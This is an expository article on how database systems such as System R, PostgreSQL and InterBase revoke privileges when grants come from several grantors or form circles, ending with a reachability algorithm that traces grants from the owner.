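# Grant graphs with circular grants and several grantors: what survives when a privilege is revoked

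## Grants, grant options and the graph they form

In a database system, a privilege is the right to perform one kind of action on one object, such as reading the rows of a particular table. Many systems let the holder of a privilege grant it to other users and later revoke it. Revoking is harder than granting because the recipient may have already granted the privilege to others, some of whom may also have received it from someone else. The system then has to work out who keeps the privilege and who loses it.

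Every object starts with an owner, normally the user who created it. PostgreSQL's *Privileges* chapter, part of the manual of a widely used open-source database, describes the starting state: for most kinds of object only the owner can do anything with it, apart from superusers, the administrators whom privilege checks do not bind. Everyone else needs a grant. In SQL, the standard language for relational databases, the owner of a table named employee lets a user named Bob read it with this command:

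`GRANT SELECT ON employee TO bob WITH GRANT OPTION;`

SELECT is SQL's name for the privilege of reading. The owner, who makes the grant, is the grantor, and Bob, who receives it, is the grantee. The closing words give Bob the grant option, which is the right to pass the privilege on. Had the owner left them out, Bob could read the table but could not let anyone else read it. To undo the grant, the owner writes:

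`REVOKE SELECT ON employee FROM bob CASCADE;`

In SQL, a revoker can write CASCADE, so that those who depend on Bob's grant lose the privilege with him, or RESTRICT, so that the system refuses the revocation while anyone depends on that grant. The following sections compare rules for the cascading case. According to PostgreSQL's *REVOKE* page, the standard requires one of the two keywords, but PostgreSQL assumes RESTRICT if the revoker writes neither.

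### System R and its record of grants

This way of sharing goes back to Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*. They designed it for System R, a relational database then under development at IBM's research laboratory in San Jose. In other systems of the time, a central administrator or the object's creator controlled who had access, and many systems relied on passwords, which outsiders could guess. System R had no central administrator in the usual sense. Any user could receive permission to create tables, and a table's creator was at first the only person with rights to it. The creator could then share the rights to read, insert, delete, update (all columns or only some) and even drop the whole table, whereas PostgreSQL reserves dropping for the owner. Purdue University's lecture slides, *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, describe the grant and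 revoke mechanism as essentially unchanged in later database systems.

Griffiths and Wade assumed that the system had identified each user correctly at login, and they did not try to stop an authorised user from copying data into a table that others could read. Revocation in their sense therefore ends future access but does not affect copies already made. It is also not quite immediate, because System R checked a user's rights to a table once per transaction (a group of commands that the system treats as one unit). A user who had passed the check kept access until the transaction ended.

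The system stored privileges in a table called SYSAUTH. Each row named a user and a table, listed which privileges the user had on that table, and showed whether the user could grant them to others. A companion table, SYSCOLAUTH, listed the individual columns that a user could update. Griffiths and Wade observe that if users could grant privileges but never revoke them, two SYSAUTH rows for each user and table would be enough, one for the privileges with the grant option and one for those without. The system can decide whether Bob may read the employee table without a record of who gave him the privilege.

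To support revocation, the system must record who granted each privilege, for two reasons. First, grantors may withdraw only what they themselves gave. Suppose that two users have each let Bob read the table and one of them revokes her grant. If the record shows only that Bob may read the table, the system cannot determine whether he still may. Second, Bob may have made grants himself, and to find them the system must be able to look up the rows in which he is the grantor. System R therefore moved to as many as two rows for every combination of grantee, table and grantor.

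The SQL standard kept the idea. According to CrateDB's *SQL Authorizationid*, an online copy of a chapter from *SQL-99 Complete, Really*, the standard describes a privilege by its object, the user who granted it, the user who may use it, the permitted action, and whether the grantee may grant it further. PostgreSQL writes the same facts in a short code. In its example, `calvin=r*w/hobbes`, the role hobbes has given the role calvin the privilege to read (`r`) with the grant option (`*`), and the privilege to update (`w`) without it. A role is PostgreSQL's term for a user or a group of users. Any privileges on the object that calvin received from another role would appear in a separate entry.

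Grantors can revoke only the grants they made themselves. If user A grants a privilege to B with the grant option and B grants it to C, PostgreSQL does not let A revoke C's privilege directly. A has to revoke B's privilege, or at least B's grant option, and let the revocation cascade to C.

### From the record to a graph

The grant graph for one privilege on one object is a directed graph that starts at the owner. It has a node for every holder and an arrow from grantor to grantee for every unrevoked grant.

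Each privilege needs its own graph, as an example from Griffiths and Wade shows (the names are added). The owner of a table gives Bob the privileges to read and to insert, both with the grant option, and gives Xenia the privilege to read, also with the grant option. Bob then gives Xenia both privileges without the grant option. The graph for reading has three arrows, two of which end at Xenia. The graph for inserting has two, from the owner to Bob and from Bob to Xenia. Xenia can use both privileges but can pass on only the privilege to read, because her only source for inserting is Bob, who withheld the grant option. Bob may not know that Xenia can let others read the table, since the owner gave her that right.

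Grants with and without the grant option are different kinds of arrow. Further arrows can leave a grantee only if at least one grant of the privilege to that person carries the option. System R stored the two kinds in separate rows even when the grantor and grantee were the same. Under the SQL standard, according to CrateDB's copy of the book, the system merges two otherwise identical privileges into one that carries the option.

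A little notation makes this exact. Write each grant as (*u*, *v*, *g*, *t*), where *u* is the grantor, *v* the grantee, *g* is 1 if the grant carries the grant option and 0 if not, and *t* is the time of the grant. A grant path to a holder *v* is a sequence of grants *e*₁, …, *e*ₖ that meets these conditions:

- the grantor of *e*₁ is the owner, and the grantee of *e*ₖ is *v*;
- the grantee of each grant is the grantor of the next;
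- *g* = 1 for every grant except possibly *e*ₖ.

The last grant in a grant path to *v* can be made with or without the grant option, since *v* doesn't need the option to hold the privilege. A holder is supported if at least one grant path leads to it, and a grant is supported if it is the last grant in some grant path.

The owner is the starting node of the graph because the owner's privileges don't depend on a grant from any other user. According to PostgreSQL's *GRANT* page, in the SQL standard an entity called _SYSTEM grants the owner's privileges, so the owner cannot revoke them. PostgreSQL instead treats owners as having granted the privileges to themselves. An owner there can give up the privilege to update, for example, as a precaution against accidents, but keeps every grant option and can restore the privilege at any time.

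When a user issues a GRANT command, System R compares the privileges named in it with those the grantor may pass on, and grants only the overlap. The order of grants therefore matters. In an example from Purdue University slides, an owner grants B the privileges to read and insert, with the grant option, and B then grants X the privileges to read and delete. X receives only the privilege to read. If B issues the command before the owner does, X receives nothing, and the owner's later grant to B does not change that. An arrow therefore has support when it enters the graph, provided that earlier revocations removed everything they should have, and can lose that support only through a later revocation.

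In real systems, users can also have privileges that were not granted to them individually. A PostgreSQL user also has the privileges of any group they belong to and those granted to PUBLIC, which covers every present and future role, so revoking a user's own read privilege might not stop that user from reading. The graph can include these privileges if each group is treated as a holder with its own node. PUBLIC's node never has outgoing grants in PostgreSQL, which does not allow grant options for PUBLIC, although the SQL standard does.

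### Recursive revocation on a chain

Griffiths and Wade define revoking a grant as restoring the state that would exist if the grant had never been made. Let *G*₁, …, *G*ₙ be all the grants of a privilege on a table, in the order in which users made them. If someone now revokes *G*ᵢ, the record must be the same as it would be after the sequence *G*₁, …, *G*ᵢ₋₁, *G*ᵢ₊₁, …, *G*ₙ.

The simplest case is a chain of two grants. The owner gives Xenia all rights on a table with the grant option, and Xenia gives all rights to Yusuf. The owner then revokes the grant to Xenia. If the history is replayed without that grant, Xenia's grant to Yusuf fails because she has no rights to give. Yusuf must therefore end up with nothing, even though no revoke command names him. This is recursive revocation, which removes the grants that the grantee could make only because of the revoked grant.

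On a plain chain, where each holder has exactly one grantor, the system can carry this out without replaying any history:

1. Delete the row for the revoked grant.
2. If that grant carried the grant option, find every row in which its grantee appears as grantor.
3. Revoke each of those grants in the same way, and continue until the system reaches holders who have passed nothing on.

In a chain of *k* grants, revoking the *i*-th removes that grant and every later one, *k* − *i* + 1 rows in total. If the revoked grant did not carry the grant option, no other grants depend on it and the revocation ends with the first step.

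The replay also explains why System R doesn't reject a command that includes privileges the grantor cannot give, but grants the ones she can. Suppose Xenia holds the read privilege from one grantor and the insert privilege from another, both with the grant option, and grants both to Yusuf in a single command. Her second grantor then revokes the insert privilege. In the replayed history, Xenia's command includes a privilege she cannot grant. Yusuf should still receive the read privilege, and he would lose it if the system rejected the whole command.

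In SQL, `REVOKE GRANT OPTION FOR` takes away the right to pass a privilege on but leaves the privilege itself. The arrow stays in the graph but now represents a grant without the grant option. With CASCADE, the holder's revoked option has the same effect on later grants as a full revocation, because those grants depended on the option. If the owner had revoked only Xenia's grant option with CASCADE, she would have kept her rights on the table and Yusuf would have lost his.

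Views, like grants, can depend on a privilege. A System R user who could read a table could also define a view on it, a virtual table whose contents come from a stored query, and then grant access to the view. In Griffiths and Wade's scheme, if a view's creator has no privileges left on an underlying table, the system deletes the view, revokes all grants of it, and deletes any other views defined on it.

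### An example with six grants

The following graph is an invented example for testing each rule in the later sections, and it is small enough to work through by hand. O owns a table, and A, B, C and D are users. Each of the six grants gives the privilege to read the table, with the grant option. The numbers are the times of the grants.

| Time | Grantor | Grantee | Grant option |
|---|---|---|---|
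| 10 | O | A | yes |
| 20 | O | B | yes |
| 30 | A | C | yes |
| 40 | C | D | yes |
| 50 | D | C | yes |
| 60 | B | C | yes |

At time 45, after the first four grants, the graph consists of the chain O→A→C→D and the grant O→B. If O revokes the grant to A at that moment, recursive revocation deletes O→A, A→C and C→D. A, C and D can no longer read the table, but B still can.

By time 70, all six grants are in place, and the same command is harder to carry out. C now has the privilege from three grantors, A, D and B, so C may keep it after losing A's grant, and whether D keeps it depends on whether C does. C and D have also granted the privilege to each other, which makes their grants circular. If O revokes the grants to both A and B, C and D have only the grants they made to each other.

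## Privileges held from several grantors

In the six-grant example, A, B and D have each granted C the privilege to read the table. If A revokes its grant, the system must decide whether the grant from B or D is enough for C to keep the privilege. Griffiths and Wade gave the general rule that users who lose one grant of a privilege keep the privilege if they also have it from an independent source.

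According to Embarcadero's *Grant Authority Implications*, part of the InterBase database manual, SQL lets several users grant the same privilege to the same person, on the assumption that they do so intentionally. Such overlaps are common, and they become more likely as more users hold the grant option.

Griffiths and Wade illustrate the rule with three privileges on the employee table (the names are added). Alice grants Xenia the read, insert and update privileges. Bob grants her read and update. Alice then revokes insert and update.

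| Privilege | Alice's grant | Bob's grant | Result for Xenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | in place | in place | keeps it, from both |
| Insert | revoked | none | loses it |
| Update | revoked | in place | keeps it, from Bob |

Alice has revoked the update privilege she granted to Xenia, but Xenia can still update the table because Bob granted her the same privilege. This is correct only if Bob could have made his grant without Alice's. If Bob had received the privilege from Xenia, who had it from Alice, his grant to Xenia would also depend on Alice's.

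### What counts as an independent source

Let *e* be the revoked grant and *v* its grantee. Another grant *f* to *v* is an independent source if some grant path ends in *f*, does not include *e*, and visits no holder twice. The last condition excludes paths that pass through *v* before ending there. It does not change who keeps the privilege, because removing the loops from a path that visits a holder twice still leaves a path from the owner to *v*. So *v* keeps the privilege exactly when at least one grant path to *v* remains after the system deletes *e*.

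When A revokes its grant to C in the six-grant example, C still has grants from B and D. C keeps the privilege only through B's grant, which is an independent source because the path O→B→C does not include A→C. D has the privilege only from C, so every path that ends in D→C has already visited C, and D's grant is not an independent source. It is less clear whether D keeps the privilege, because C made its grant to D at time 40 and did not receive B's grant until time 60. A later section discusses whether B's grant can support an older one.

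An independent source might supply the privilege without the grant option. If B had withheld the option, C could still read the table after A's revocation but could no longer support a grant to D. The system therefore has to apply the test twice, once for the privilege and once for the option, and the second time it counts only paths whose last grant carries the option. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019), in *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"*, define independence separately for each level of permission. In one of their examples, a user who loses a grant still has the right of access but not the right to grant it, so the user's own grants to two others cannot stay in place.

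### Independent of the grant or of the revoker

Griffiths and Wade describe their rule in two ways that do not always agree. Their formal definition treats a revoked grant as if it had never been made, so the grantee keeps the privilege if any chain of grants from the table's creator avoids that grant. Informally, they describe tracing every chain from the grantee back to the creator, and the grantee keeps the privilege only if at least one chain avoids the revoker altogether.

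A path that avoids the revoker also avoids the revoked grant, since that grant starts at the revoker. But a path that avoids the revoked grant can still go through the revoker and leave by a different grant. A system that requires a path avoiding the revoker therefore never removes fewer privileges than one that requires only a path avoiding the revoked grant, and it sometimes removes more.

When A revokes from C in the six-grant example, the two requirements give the same result, because the path O→B→C avoids both the grant A→C and A itself. They give different results in a smaller graph. Suppose that O, the owner, grants the privilege to A at time 10 and to B at time 20, and that B grants it to A at time 30, all with the grant option. O then revokes its grant to A. If the history is replayed without that grant, O's grant to B and B's grant to A both succeed, so A holds the privilege. But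 if A needed a source independent of the revoker, A would lose the privilege, because every grant path starts at O. So would anyone else from whom the owner revoked a grant, however many other grants they had.

If a path does not "pass through" the node where it starts, the two descriptions agree when the revoker is the owner, but they can still conflict when the revoker is further down the graph. Suppose the owner O grants the privilege to M, M grants it to A and B, and B grants it to A. If M revokes its grant to A, the remaining path is O→M→B→A, which passes through M. A keeps the privilege under the formal definition but loses it under the informal description.

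Griffiths and Wade's published algorithm gives the same result as their formal definition in both cases. It never deletes a grantee's grant from someone other than the revoker, unless that grantor's own support has failed. In the three-grant graph, A has made no grants, so the algorithm deletes only O's grant to A, and B's grant to A stays. The informal description looks like a slip, but independence of the revoker has since become a useful idea.

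*Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) defines a user *j* as independent of a user *i* if at least one path from the owner to *j* does not contain *i*. The paper uses this definition to formalise a classification by Hagström and colleagues, in which revokers can choose between a weak and a strong revocation. A weak revocation does not affect other grantors' grants to the same person, while a strong revocation also removes the grants of those who are not independent of the revoker. System R's REVOKE command is weak.

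In the three-grant graph, a weak revocation by O leaves A with B's grant. A strong revocation also removes B's grant to A, because B's right to make that grant came from O. B can still read the table. In the six-grant example, even a strong revocation by A would leave C with the privilege, because B received its right directly from the owner.

Cramer and Casini's *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* shows with an example that strong revocation is hard to define well. Alice, who owns the object, grants a privilege to Bob and to Xenia, and Bob also grants it to Xenia. Alice then strongly revokes Bob's privilege, and the revocation extends to everyone who depends on him. In Hagström and colleagues' version, this removes Bob's grant to Xenia. Xenia now counts as having lost a permission, so the system also removes any grant to her from a grantor who is not independent of Alice. This includes Alice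 herself, so Xenia loses Alice's direct grant too, although Alice never revoked it. If Alice had revoked Bob's privilege before he made his grant, Xenia would have kept hers.

Cramer and Casini avoid this by defining revocation in terms of paths. When Alice revokes Bob's privilege, every path on which Alice comes before Bob is blocked. Bob loses the privilege, as does anyone reachable only through him, and Xenia keeps Alice's direct grant whichever of the two acts first.

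### Why C should keep the privilege

Suppose A had a good reason to revoke C's privilege. The argument that B's grant should still stand has three premises, and not all of them apply to every revoker.

The first premise is that grantors are responsible only for the grants they made themselves. When A made the grant to C, A decided that C should be able to read the table, and by revoking the grant A withdraws that decision. B made a separate decision, which A has no authority to withdraw. Griffiths and Wade assumed this division of responsibility when they let grantors revoke only what they had granted.

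But one grantor's decision can depend on another's even when the two grants are recorded separately. B may have granted the privilege to C only because A already trusted C. If A then revokes its own grant because C misused the data, B's grant remains even though the reason for it is gone. The graph records where a grantor's authority came from, but not why the grantor used it. The natural remedy is for A to tell B, who can then decide whether to revoke as well. This leaves B responsible for its own grant, but it works only if A knows that B made one.

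According to the second premise, every grant path derives its authority from the owner. O gave B the grant option, which allows B to choose further readers, and B chose C. The path O→B→C does not depend on A. A and B are both one step from the owner, and nothing in the graph ranks A's judgement about C above B's. Rosenthal and Sciore, in *Extending SQL's Grant Operation to Limit Privileges*, make it a design principle that users may limit only grants that derive from their own. A user therefore may not restrict how someone else exercises a right to grant that they received independently of that user.

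This premise protects C against A but not against O. B's right to choose C came from O, and O can take that right back. If O wants C to lose the privilege, C can't appeal to O's authority to keep it.

The last premise is that a power to end other people's grants would amount to a veto. Rosenthal and Sciore describe a "Vote" privilege that each head of a United Nations delegation holds with the grant option. If every head could also impose limits on the others, any delegation could stop its rivals from voting. Similarly, in the six-grant example, if A's revocation ended B's grant to C, A could take the privilege from anyone B had granted it to, and B could do the same to A's grantees.

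Rosenthal and Sciore criticise an earlier model by Bertino, Jajodia and Samarati, in which a user can issue a negative authorisation, an explicit record that someone may not use a privilege. It applies to the whole graph, whichever path the privilege came by. Rosenthal and Sciore argue that people are much less likely to be shut out, by accident or malice, if a limit applies only along the paths below the person who sets it.

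The veto argument is convincing where the grantors have their authority side by side, as the heads of delegation do. It has little force where all the other grantors' authority derives from the revoker. Strong revocation, in the sense of Hagström and colleagues, does not give A a veto over B, because it does not affect grants from independent grantors. It also gives the owner no new power, since the owner can already end every path by revoking the grant that starts it. When O revokes its grant to A in the three-grant graph, it is unclear whether O meant to exclude A, which O has the right to do, or only to withdraw one grant. System R withdraws only that grant, so an owner who wants to exclude A has to deal with B's grant too.

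Rosenthal and Sciore propose a more precise tool for this, which would let grantors attach two conditions to a grant, one on when the grantee may use the privilege and one on when the grantee may pass it on. Conditions accumulate along a path, so no one can grant a privilege with fewer restrictions than apply to their own. Grantors can change the conditions later, and a condition that is never true has the same effect as a revocation.

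In the three-grant graph, O could revoke its grant to A and add a condition to its grant to B forbidding anyone to pass the privilege on to A. The system would then revoke B's grant to A because it violates the condition. The condition would also cover grants to A by anyone who has the privilege through B, while B and B's other grantees would keep what they have. It would not affect grants by anyone whose authority did not come through O's grant to B. Rosenthal and Sciore presented this as a theory and named implementation as the most important next step.

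### Why A might object

A may have revoked the grant because it no longer trusts C. Cramer and colleagues distinguish between revoking a user's rights because the user has moved to another position in the company and revoking them because the user has abused them. They use this distinction to decide what should happen to the grants the user has made. It makes sense to keep those grants when an employee changes jobs and to delete them when a user is no longer trusted. The reason for the revocation matters just as much for the grants the user has received from others. A issues the same command whether C has merely stopped working for A or has leaked the table. In the first case, C may still be working for B and need B's grant, but in the second, B's grant leaves the table open to the person who leaked it.

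However, removing B's grant would not be enough to keep C out, because B could make the same grant again. Cramer and Casini therefore distinguish ordinary revocations from resilient ones, which a later grant cannot override. They also distinguish revocation, which takes away rights that someone already has, from denial, which can be directed at someone who has no rights yet and makes later grants to them ineffective.

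A lasting denial that overrides every other grantor is the veto that Rosenthal and Sciore warned against. Cramer and Casini make the power to impose one a separate permission, which the owner holds at first and can give to others. They also consider what happens if the owner gives it to the wrong person. Alice, the owner, grants a privilege to Bob and gives Carol the power to override other grantors. Carol uses it to remove Bob's privilege, and Alice then decides that Carol cannot be trusted and takes the power back. In Cramer and Casini's scheme, Bob regains the privilege at that point, because an override blocks grants without deleting them. If Carol's revocation had deleted Alice's grant, Bob would still be without the privilege until someone granted it again. Distrust is a good reason to provide a second command of this kind, under the owner's control, but not to let every ordinary revocation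 override independent grantors.

Griffiths and Wade concede that a grantor might also object to being unable to tell what a revocation will do. In their example, Xenia receives the same privilege from Alice at time 5 and from Bob at time 10, and grants it to Yusuf at time 15. Alice may have given Xenia the privilege only so that she would pass it to Yusuf, perhaps because the three form a chain of management. Alice would then expect Yusuf to lose it when she revokes her grant, but he keeps it because of Bob's grant. Alice may not know about that grant, and she can't look up Xenia's other grants to predict the result. Griffiths and Wade call this "unattractive but acceptable" if Alice does not mind whether Yusuf keeps the privilege. For grantors who do mind, they propose labelled grants, which tie a grant to one source.

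Embarcadero gives a similar warning to InterBase users. Two users, GALENA and SUDHANSHU, each give a third, SPINOZA, the privilege to insert rows into a table, with the grant option. After GALENA revokes her grant, SPINOZA can still insert rows and let others do so, although GALENA believes that SPINOZA can no longer insert anything.

GALENA's mistake comes from what she can see, and better information would correct it without changing who keeps the privilege. Sybase, another database maker, advises administrators to work out the consequences before they revoke. It recommends sorting the list of permissions by grantor, finding the grants that the person has made with administrative rights, and drawing a tree diagram if the chains are complicated. In its example, several grantors have given a user called Beth the same read permission.

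This advice helps only administrators who can see the whole list. Showing it to an ordinary grantor such as Alice would reveal whom the other grantors trust. Even an administrator's list can be out of date by the time of the revocation. The system could at least report, after each revocation, whether the grantee still has the privilege. GALENA would then know that she had not removed SPINOZA's access, though not who else had granted it.

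The third complaint is that a user's friends can defeat a justified revocation. If C expects A to revoke a privilege, C can ask B to grant it as well beforehand. A's revocation then has no effect on C's access. B only has to issue one command, and need not know that A is unhappy with C.

The usual answer is that B acted under the owner's authority and in its own name, so O can find B's grant in the record and act on it. If O revokes B's grant option with CASCADE, B can still read the table but its grant to C disappears. Once A has revoked too, C has only the grant from D, which derives from C itself, so C loses the privilege. But so does everyone else who depended on B's grants, and O has to notice the problem first. This complaint is therefore stronger than the one about visibility. If an owner has given many users the grant option and does not track how they use it, C can keep the privilege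 as long as one of them is willing to grant it.

### What database products tell administrators to do

Embarcadero's *Revocation Restrictions* states that in InterBase, only the user who granted a privilege can revoke it, and that a revocation does not affect privileges granted by other users.

Embarcadero gives an administrator two ways to remove SPINOZA's privilege completely. Every user who granted the privilege can revoke it, or the table's owner can revoke it from all users of the table and then grant it again to those who should keep it. The second option is much less precise than a command that overrides only GALENA's and SUDHANSHU's grants to SPINOZA, because everyone loses the privilege for a time. The owner also needs a correct list of who should get it back. The new grants come directly from the owner, so the graph no longer contains the grants made by intermediate users.

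Vertica's *Privilege ownership chains*, from the documentation of a database for data analysis, likewise requires each original grantor to revoke the privilege they granted. The only exception is that a superuser and the object's owner may revoke each other's grants. Neither can directly revoke a grant that an ordinary user made further down the chain.

Revoking the owner's grant at the head of the chain with CASCADE can still remove a grant further down. If anyone along the chain also holds the privilege from a second, independent grantor, removing it requires revoking that grant as well.

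Firebird, an open-source database, lets administrators remove a privilege more precisely, by revoking individual grants. According to Firebird's *Statements for Revoking Privileges*, when a grant names a user as its grantor with the clause GRANTED BY, only that user can revoke it, but an administrator can act as that user by including the same clause in a REVOKE command. In the six-grant example, an administrator could remove C's privilege by revoking A's grant in A's name and B's grant in B's name, without affecting anyone else who received the privilege from A or B. The administrator still has to know who the grantors are. PostgreSQL has a similar clause. In the mailing-list thread *Revoke Connect Privilege from Database not working*, David G. Johnston reported that a REVOKE command had left another role's grant in place, because PostgreSQL treats a superuser's command as if the owner had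 issued it unless the clause names a different grantor.

Teradata's database for large data warehouses takes the opposite approach. According to Teradata's *Rules for Revoking Privileges*, anyone with the necessary privileges can revoke a privilege from a user, no matter how many grantors gave it. An administrator doesn't have to find every grantor or ask each of them to act, and GALENA could have removed SPINOZA's access without SUDHANSHU's help if she had the necessary privileges. The more people have those privileges, the more people can veto a grant. If the grant option were enough to revoke a privilege, each head of delegation in Rosenthal and Sciore's example could take the vote away from the others.

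## Circular grants and the path back to the owner

The simplest way for a system to handle several grantors is the local test. When A revokes its grant to C, the system looks for another grant of the same privilege to C. If it finds one, C keeps the privilege and the revocation stops there. If it finds none, C loses the privilege, and the system applies the same test to everyone C had granted it to. The test takes little work because the system only has to read the rows in which C is the grantee, but it doesn't check how the other grantors got the privilege.

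Griffiths and Wade expected their readers to think of this test first, and warned that it "does not detect cycles". If two users have granted the privilege to each other, each passes the test because of the other's grant.

### Where the local test goes wrong

In the six-grant example at time 70, C has grants from A, B and D, and D has a grant from C. Suppose A revokes its grant to C. C still has grants from B and D, so the local test correctly changes nothing else. Then B also revokes its grant to C. C's only remaining grant is from D, and the local test lets C keep the privilege. The system doesn't check D, because nobody has revoked D's grant from C.

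Four grants remain: O→A, O→B, C→D and D→C. No arrow leads from O, A or B to C or D. Everyone except D who had granted C the privilege has revoked it, yet C and D can still read the table. Their two grants are orphaned grants, which the system still records although no grant path from the owner supports them.

Ordinary commands can't repair this, because grantors can revoke only their own grants, and C and D made the two that remain. If O revoked its grants to A and B with CASCADE, A and B would lose the privilege and C and D would keep it. O could grant the privilege to C again and then revoke it, but C would still have D's grant. Unless an administrator can revoke a grant in C's or D's name, as in Firebird, the two keep the privilege until one of them gives it up or someone drops the table.

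If the system accepts self-grants, C doesn't need D to keep the privilege. C can grant it to itself with the grant option, which adds an arrow from C's node back to the same node. The local test counts that arrow as a remaining grant, even after everyone else has revoked theirs. A system can easily refuse self-grants, but that doesn't stop pairs such as C and D from granting the privilege to each other.

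A check for pairs of users who grant the privilege to each other would miss longer circles. Suppose C grants the privilege to D, D to E, E to F, and F to C. Once the grants from outside the circle are revoked, each of the four still has exactly one grant, from another member of the circle.

Looking a fixed number of steps further back does not help either. If the system follows grants back for at most *k* steps, in a circle with more than *k* members it finds *k* different grantors, each with a grant from the next. It would find the same on a legitimate chain whose owner is more than *k* steps away, so it has to accept both or reject both.

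A circular grant can also preserve privileges for users outside the circle. In an example from Griffiths and Wade, A creates a table and grants all privileges on it to X. X and Y grant them to each other, and X also grants them to Z. When A revokes its grant to X, all three should lose their privileges. Under the local test all three keep them, including Z, who is not part of the circle. X could also keep granting them to anyone, because the circle now sustains the privileges without A.

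Deleting every circular grant would also be wrong. After A's revocation in the six-grant example, but before B's, C→D is part of a circle. It is also the last grant in the path O→B→C→D, and D has no other source. Deleting it would take the privilege from D while D still has valid support.

One grant from outside can support a circle of any length. If B grants the privilege to E in the circle of four, E supports F, F supports C, and C supports D. D's grant to E closes the circle. It gives E nothing new but is harmless while B's grant remains. When B revokes, all four should lose the privilege together, because no chain of grants from the owner reaches the circle any longer.

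### The reachability rule

A holder keeps the privilege if and only if at least one grant path from the owner to that holder remains. A grant stays in the record if and only if it is the last grant in some grant path from the owner.

According to Actian, which maintains the Ingres database, every grant by someone other than the owner depends on grants that the owner made with the grant option. This also holds for circular grants. If C and D get their authority only from each other, neither has authority that comes from the owner.

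The condition that every grant in a path except the last must carry the grant option is easy to get wrong when a holder has grants of both kinds. Change the six-grant example so that B withholds the grant option from C, and let A revoke its grant to C. These grants remain:

| Grantor | Grantee | Grant option |
|---|---|---|
| O | A | yes |
| O | B | yes |
| B | C | no |
| C | D | yes |
| D | C | yes |

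A system might wrongly allow C to grant the privilege to D if it checks separately that a path from the owner reaches C and that C has the grant option. The path runs through B, but C's grant option comes from D. D could give C that option only because C had given it to D, so the option does not come from the owner.

Under the definition of a grant path, O→B→C is a valid path to C, but no path can continue from it because B's grant to C does not carry the grant option. No valid path from O supports C→D or D→C, so the system deletes both. C can still read the table but can't let others read it, and D can no longer read it.

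### Why the local test gives a different answer

The difference between the two rules can be stated exactly. Let *E* be the set of grants that remain once the system has deleted the revoked one. For any set *S* of users, let *F*(*S*) contain the owner and everyone to whom a member of *S* has granted the privilege with the grant option:

*F*(*S*) = {O} ∪ {*v* : (*u*, *v*, 1, *t*) ∈ *E* for some *u* ∈ *S* and some time *t*}

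Let *S* be the set of users who may grant the privilege. It should satisfy *S* = *F*(*S*), which means that *S* consists of the owner and every user who has the grant option from a member of *S*. With a self-grant, that member can be the same user.

This equation can have more than one solution, so it is not a definition. After A and B both revoke their grants to C in the original example, {O, A, B} is a solution. So is {O, A, B, C, D}, because C holds a grant from D and D holds one from C. {O, A, B, C} is not a solution, because C has granted the option to D, who is missing from the set.

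The reachability rule picks the smallest solution, which consists of the owner and everyone the owner reaches through grants that carry the option. This set satisfies the equation. Every other solution contains this set, because a solution must include the owner and, whenever it includes the grantor of a grant with the option, it must also include the grantee. Following each path from the owner one grant at a time therefore shows that everyone on it is in the solution. The system then adds those to whom a member of the smallest solution has granted the privilege without the option. They hold the privilege but can't pass it on.

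The local test leaves the largest solution in place. It removes a user's power to grant only when no remaining grant gives that user the grant option. Among users who support one another, nobody can be the first to lose their last such grant, because it comes from a member of the group who still has the power to grant. The test therefore accepts any set of users who support one another, whether or not the owner supports any of them. It accepts C's privilege because of D's grant, and accepts D's grant because C has the privilege.

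The two solutions differ only when the graph contains circular grants. Suppose we trace the option back from any member of a solution to a member who granted it to them, then to a member who granted it to that person, and so on. Without circular grants, we never reach the same person twice. The number of users is finite, so the chain must end, and it can end only at the owner, who is the only member who needs no grantor. Every member is then reachable from the owner, so there is only one solution. A system that prevents circular grants can therefore use the local test safely, and PostgreSQL checks for them when users make grants.

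The same problem arises in memory management. A running program creates objects that refer to one another, and the language's runtime system must free the objects that the program can no longer use. With reference counting, the runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object when its count reaches zero. Two objects that refer to each other keep each other's count at one, even after the program has lost every other reference to them. Tracing instead starts from the variables that the program can use directly, follows every reference from there, and frees whatever it has not reached. In a grant graph, the owner corresponds to those variables and a grant corresponds to a reference. Leaving an unreachable cycle in place is more serious in a database. Unfreed objects waste memory but the program cannot reach them, while C and D can go on using a privilege that they should have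 lost.

Some product manuals describe revocation as if it were a matter of counting. According to *REVOKE SYSTEM PRIVILEGE*, a page in the Mimer SQL database manual, a user loses a system privilege only when the last instance of it is gone. If that instance carried the grant option, the grants that the user made under it go too. This rule is correct when the instances come from independent grantors. If an instance from D counts even though D's authority comes from C, the rule is the same as the local test. The manual's summary does not settle how the software treats circular grants, but an administrator who relied on it alone would expect C and D to keep their access.

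### Tracing from the owner

The system can find the smallest solution by searching the graph outward from the owner. After a revocation, it proceeds as follows:

1. Delete the revoked grant. If the command revoked only the grant option, keep the grant but record that it no longer carries the option.
2. Put the owner on a list of users who may grant the privilege.
3. Take a user from the list and mark every grant that this user has made. If a marked grant carries the option and its grantee has never been on the list, add the grantee to the list.
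4. Repeat step 3 until the list is empty.
5. Delete every unmarked grant.

Users keep the privilege if they are the owner or if they have received at least one marked grant. The following table shows the search on the six-grant example. In the first two rows, A and then B revoke their grants to C. The last two rows start again from all six grants, and O revokes its grant to A and then its grant to B.

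| Revoked grant | Grants left before the search | Users the search visits | Grants it deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→C | O→A, O→B, C→D, D→C, B→C | O, A, B, C, D | none |
| then B→C | O→A, O→B, C→D, D→C | O, A, B | C→D, D→C |
| O→A | O→B, A→C, C→D, D→C, B→C | O, B, C, D | A→C |
| then O→B | C→D, D→C, B→C | O | C→D, D→C, B→C |

After A's revocation, the search reaches C through B, and D through C. It then marks D's grant to C but does not visit C again. After B's revocation, the search ends at A and B, so it never reaches the grants between C and D. The same happens when O withdraws its grants to A and B, and then only O can read the table.

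Each user enters the list at most once, so the search reads each grant at most once, and step 5 goes through the grants once more. The total running time is linear in the number of grants, as long as the system can look up a user's grants directly. If it had to read the whole grant table for each user it visited, the time could grow with the number of users times the number of grants.

The system does this extra work only when someone revokes a privilege. Griffiths and Wade expected users to access tables often and revoke privileges rarely, which makes slower revocation easier to accept. Even so, they avoided an explicit search by having System R record the time of each grant and compare the times.

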